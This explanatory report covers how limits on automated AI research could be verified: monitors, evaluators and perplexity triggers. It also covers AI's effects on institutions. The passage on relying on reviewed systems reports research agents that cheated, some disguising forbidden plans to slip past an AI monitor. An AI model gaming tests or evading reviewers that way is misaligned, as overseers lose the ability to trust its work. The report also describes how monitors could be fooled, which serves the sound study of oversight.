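In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because a steady 10-megawatt load could also be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

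More efficient training methods will make dangerous training runs harder to detect. Suppose that such a run needs 100,000 H100s today. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the same run would need only 1,000 in two years, and the site would look like a hospital. If computing needs fell by two thirds a year instead, reaching 1,000 would take about four years.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

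Inspectors who have found a data center still need to know how its owner uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a site's power use a rough indicator of its computing. It also reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work when the operator cooperates, but that nobody had systematically tested this against operators trying to hide their activity.

A small experiment has since produced encouraging results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. Software trained only on this recording flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training. In continuous use it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised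 one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method works only if the original recording is trustworthy, because an operator who corrupted it could make the monitor miss forbidden training without anyone noticing.

The experiment used one chip and a very small model. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. A real system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting inspectors.

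A monitor that can tell training from other uses could catch the training runs that automated researchers launch but miss the research that led to them. Automated researchers plan experiments and write code by running a model that a company has already trained, and on a power sensor this would probably look much like serving customers.

Other tools would record more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as raw evidence of what they did. An inspector could also rerun a small random sample of the declared work and check that the results match. Features built into the chips could reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues say these features have unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust chips that its rival designed.

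Companies and states would also worry about inspectors stealing their secrets. One answer is a secure computer that both sides have examined. The company would load its model, the inspector would load a test, and the computer would output only a short result such as "pass". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version of this in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers could hack current versions. If the technology became reliable, companies would have less reason to redact the evidence that outside assessors most need, as Anthropic did with METR.

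Some rules may be impossible to check by any of these means. One of the Institute for Progress's examples would allow reinforcement learning only for the purpose of making a model safer. That rule and Amodei's exemption for safety work both depend on what researchers intend, but the code and the computing may look the same whatever the intent. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so small experiments that led to a much better training method could escape notice.

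### What insiders can report

People inside a company may know what a project is for. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These three need little new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

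Automation reduces the number of people who know about a violation. Suppose that each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, it falls to about 18%. Legal protection can make each person more willing to report, but it doesn't increase the number of people who know. California's SB 53, for example, already protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger.

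Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company to observe its research. They can ask about unreleased models, read internal discussions and notice when a "safety" project seems to be about something else. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a report on each advanced system's abilities and safeguards before using the system internally, and share the report with selected staff and government agencies. Evaluators could then check the report against what they see.

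Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, less than three months after he proposed the idea. It is too early to know whether they will catch problems the company has missed or would rather not discuss. The early signs are mixed. METR's investigation of Anthropic produced the best outside estimate so far of how much AI is speeding up research there, despite the redactions. But Mowshowitz's complaint that evaluators still lack the full access they were promised is serious, because they can't report on projects they haven't been told about.

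Even with full access, a few evaluators would need automated monitoring to follow tens of thousands of agents. Unless they brought their own monitoring systems, they would have to rely on the company's. One useful test would be for the company to let evaluators plant a few harmless violations and count how many its monitors found.

### Choosing what should trigger action

A rule also needs a trigger, a measurement that determines when a company or regulator should act. The amount of computing used in training is relatively easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favors, would reflect many of them. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who for this reason considers perplexity a much better guide than computing alone.

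Suppose that two models read the same four tokens, and that each gives the correct tokens these probabilities:

| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| **Newer model** | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0.68 | 2.0 |

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and it expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. That number is about 2.2 for the older model and 2.0 for the newer one. This small improvement would take the newer model into the range where Pachocki expects major new abilities.

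OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that perplexity will stay useful as a measure however much of the research AI does. That matters because the paper suggests that AI could produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for monitoring to keep up. Developers can also track perplexity while training a model, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

Pachocki admits that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to test other models.

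The way a model divides words into tokens can change its score on the same text. Suppose two models each give the next word a 25% chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its average per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Measuring the score per character would remove this difference.

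Longer reasoning, another of Pachocki's caveats, is a bigger problem because it doesn't lower a model's perplexity. If a model could solve 20% of a set of research problems with a minute of reasoning and 60% with an hour, its perplexity would be the same in both cases. A company that had reached an agreed limit could therefore keep improving its automated researchers without breaking the rule. Regulators would also have to test what the whole system can do with plenty of time and computing power.

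The Institute for Progress gives other examples of possible triggers, such as a certain rate of improvement, or an AI system finding a practical way to break widely used encryption. The attack that Anthropic's unreleased models found in November came partway toward such a break. Such triggers are closer to the harm people worry about, but they are met only once the dangerous ability exists.

OpenAI's proposal also needs a measurable condition for exceeding each limit. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI has since complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. A shared test could help, provided someone outside the companies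 chose the text, kept it secret and ran the test on the models the companies actually use.

### The capacity of public testing bodies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would most likely be the one to check automated research. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from about $10 million a year to at least $84 million, roughly what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, and has recommended a staff of 184. It thinks handling fully automated research would take much more.

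The Institute for Progress considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside frontier developers. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for income, though a president could still pressure them.

Verification research is also a very small field, with barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical side by some optimistic counts. The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium in which CAISI and the industry would fund prototypes, share equipment and eventually build a data center whose work outsiders could fully verify. Equipment is a serious obstacle because a single rack of the latest AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, almost a third of CAISI's yearly budget.

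The consortium's most useful project might be a cheating contest. Teams would get small groups of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or proving that another team had. This would test the tools against people trying to defeat them. Real spies would be better at cheating than the contestants, so a system that survived the contest would still need tougher tests before a government relied on it.

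### Companies in one country and rival states

The Institute for Progress thinks a government might be able to enforce limits on its own companies without any new technology, because it can threaten legal action. It can demand records, question employees under oath and punish false answers. Rival states have no such authority over each other, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty.

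| Check | Between companies in one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Ready if the law makes sellers report their customers | Partial, because a state can track the chips it sells but not those its rival makes or smuggles |
| Satellites and power records | Useful as a backup to permits and required declarations | Satellites can find large sites now, but power records need the rival's cooperation |
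| Records of chip use | Usable now if regulators can demand company logs and punish false ones | Not ready, because both sides would have to trust the recording devices |
| Staff reports | Usable now, and stronger with legal protection | Unreliable, because an informant may face prison for treason |
| Embedded evaluators | In early use at Anthropic | Unlikely soon, because each side would fear spying |
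| Perplexity and other tests | Possible once companies agree on a common test | Possible only with a secure computer that both sides trust |

Companies that want to hold back together could therefore start with legal duties and outside evaluators while researchers develop better tools. American and Chinese negotiators have far fewer options. Intelligence agencies could supply some of the missing evidence, as they have for nuclear treaties, but a government may not want to share evidence that would expose a source.

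The Institute for Progress warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a data center is switched off than to confirm that it is doing only permitted research. For now, rival states might find a complete halt easier to verify than a moderate slowdown, though much harder to accept.

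## What AI does to the institutions that govern it

Even with perfect monitoring, people would still have to decide what to do about the findings, and AI is changing their ability to do so. Companies and governments that can buy AI labor will need fewer workers, soldiers and officials, which could leave the public with less influence over them. But AI could also make institutions better at governing by helping people reach agreement, predict events and find faults.

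### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting. They think it may matter more that businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labor equals about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

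Competition could remove the need for people in companies and governments. A company that waits for managers to approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide at once, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind a rival that doesn't. As AI replaces people, they have less labor to withhold. A strike does little damage to a company with few employees, and people who earn less have less influence, as customers, over what companies produce.

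Governments rely on people in several ways that protect the public:

| What a government needs | How this protects people | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The government has a reason to educate people and keep them productive | Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages |
| Police and soldiers | They can refuse orders, or decline to defend a hated ruler | Automated weapons and surveillance need fewer people |
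| Officials and judges | They use discretion, and the public can question them | AI could draft and apply laws too complex for people to follow |

Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, would make people depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Unlike a coup, the outcomes they describe don't require anyone to plan them. In the milder one, people get richer but have little say in how society develops. In the severe one, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

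Something similar could happen much sooner inside an AI company. Companies had reason to listen to the employees who signed the July letter on pacing, because those employees would have been hard to replace. A company that had fully automated its research could ignore such a letter.

The argument probably overstates how much being needed protects people. Slave owners in the American South needed slave labor so much that they went to war to keep it, and that need was a reason to deny enslaved people freedom. Workers gain influence when they can refuse to work, and their ability to refuse depends on laws and allies as well as on how useful they are.

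*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The objection is reasonable because AI companies need power stations, enforceable contracts and peace, which a society in serious decline might not provide. Slow adoption would also give people more time to respond.

Some early evidence on how AI affects individual judgment comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but people tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of these signs. The paper also suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win while their human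 members mostly accept the AI's judgments, human values could lose influence well before most people lose their jobs.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a country that depends on income from AI with one that depends on income from oil. Governments that get their money from natural resources have less reason to invest in their people, which is one explanation for the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty.

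Governments have a financial incentive to fund schooling because they tax what pupils later earn. Suppose a year of school costs a government $15,000 and adds $80,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 25%, the government gets back $20,000, which more than covers the cost. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government would get back only $5,000 and would need some other reason to fund the schooling.

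Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. According to The Intelligence Curse, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect the curse to take hold as more governments come to depend on AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. They think it would be worse than the oil version, because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out and can replace soldiers and officials.

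Oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

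*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, provides some of the best-known evidence that oil harms democracy. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But comparing countries can make older differences look like effects of oil. Saudi Arabia and Sweden, for example, differed in many ways before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to prevent or undermine democracy.

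Andersen and Ross replied that the long record hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, and oil became an obstacle to democracy in authoritarian countries only after their governments took control of the industry. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, likewise suggest that the curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialize, and oil arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

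This evidence supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Oil money that goes straight to an autocrat may help him stay in power, but established democracies seem much safer. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person.

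AI profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Competition between them could also pass much of the gain to customers, leaving less revenue for governments. But no oil state has been able to do without soldiers and officials, so the history of oil can't test the most worrying part of the analogy, which is that AI might let a government do without them.

People can also have political power that doesn't come from their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend large sums on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Courts protect the rights of prisoners and of people too ill to work. These examples are good evidence that governments won't automatically abandon anyone who isn't productive. However, pensioners have allies among workers, who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves. Votes and court rulings also matter only if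 officials and police carry them out. Democracies therefore have good reason to settle, while people still have bargaining power, who may command the government's AI and who has a claim on AI profits.

### Helping people decide together

Governing well also requires people to agree on what to do, which can take a long time. Public consultation helped produce a widely praised system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but the process took 20 years, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*.

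Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a much faster way to find agreement. They called their system the "Habermas machine" after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Their experiments, published in *Science*, involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

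1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. People ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and people ranked the new versions.

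Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They chose one person at random from each of 75 groups, trained that person to write group statements and offered a bonus for popular ones. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after AI mediation, roughly as if one person had changed sides in every fifth group. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. The AI's statements also gave minority views at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

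The team then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions across the groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the method may matter more than the AI. The machine could not check facts, so it could produce an ill-informed statement if the participants were ill-informed. The assembly also skipped the expert testimony that such meetings normally include, which would matter a great deal for a subject as technical as automated research. A useful replication would include expert testimony, professional mediators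 and a decision with real consequences.

People may also trust AI too much or too little. In a 2025 letter summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. In a German survey experiment, respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than an identical one run by humans.

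If officials also simulated the participants to save more time, they could mistake a divided public for a united one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents standing in for the members of real groups agreed with each other more than the people had.

### Forecasting, auditing and safety research

Better forecasts would give institutions more time to prepare. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to predict six events. Those who could consult an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker assistant. But one advanced assistant had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and it seemed to help almost as much as the one designed to give good advice. People can therefore benefit from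 an AI adviser without being able to tell whether its advice is sound.

AI was approaching the best human forecasters by October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute compared them using the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so a 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. Forecasts of unprecedented events, such as the effects of full automation, will remain much harder to check.

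AI can also help people audit other AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to critique code, and it found more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The best evidence on automated safety research comes from an August 2026 study involving Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in smaller models, including deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

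improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of its test results, which is calculated by multiplying the results and then taking a root. A method that scored 90%, 90% and 0% on three tests would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult test.

The leading methods improved on the original models for all ten problems, even on tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

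Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably included some luck. The agents could also use tests to check whether they were succeeding. They would have no such test for a dangerous flaw in a new model that nobody had yet learned to measure. Some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, so safety research could still fall behind research on capabilities.

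In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behavior of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is encouraging for using a trusted model to correct a stronger one, though the test covered only those ten problems.

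### Governments take up AI late

Tools like these will help companies more than regulators if the companies adopt them first. In August, OpenAI's median researcher was spending $600 a day on coding agents, which comes to $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget would pay for agents for about 67 people.

Governments more broadly started slowly but have been catching up. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% had deployed AI, while 70% said a shortage of skills was a barrier. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. These figures don't measure how much officials rely on AI, because a small trial counts as much as a tool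 that thousands of people use every day.

Even a short delay matters when models improve quickly. If an agency takes a year to approve a model and time horizons double every four months, its model will handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest one can. The gap will be wider if the company keeps its best model for internal use. An agency could approve new models faster for testing AI companies than for decisions about members of the public, where caution is often justified because a faulty system can wrongly deny someone a benefit or a visa.

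Political decisions can also cut off an agency's access to AI. After President Trump told federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, an agency that had built its work around Claude would have needed a replacement.

### Relying on the systems under review

A regulator that does adopt the best AI will probably have to get it from a company it regulates. That model might share the faults of the model under review, or even favor it. Reviewers can easily end up using the same model they are reviewing. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran their agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and also used it to approve the agents' code and confirm cases of cheating.

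The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. The true rate could be higher, because the number of cases the monitors missed is unknown. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of the faults. If the second also misses 60% of the faults that the first misses, both will miss 6%. Using models from different companies should help, but companies train on much of the same text, so their models may share weaknesses.

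Institutions can rely on AI advice most safely when people can check it without trusting the AI that gave it. A person can run a program that supposedly breaks into a system, or look up the document that an AI auditor cites. A claim that a new model has no hidden goals is much harder to check. For such questions, AI can suggest where to look, but its failure to find anything shouldn't be enough to approve the new model.

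### Signs of which effect is winning

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking labor's and AI's shares of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex laws have become. A fall in labor's share would weaken people's bargaining position, but it wouldn't show that they had lost political power. It would be more worrying if governments also began to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, cut spending on people who don't work, and ignored election results that those companies disliked. If public services held up and voters could still impose rules on the companies as labor's share fell, that would be good evidence for the critics of the oil analogy.

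Signs that AI was strengthening institutions would include agencies finding serious faults before companies reported them, and moving faster from a warning to a binding decision. Faster decisions alone could just mean that officials had stopped reading what they approved. An agency could test for this by planting the same faults in files for two teams, one with AI tools and one without. It could then secretly give the first team an AI adviser instructed to conceal some faults. If the first team found more faults than the second when its AI was honest, and still caught most of the faults the adviser was instructed to conceal, the agency would have good reason to think that AI was improving its judgment rather than replacing it.
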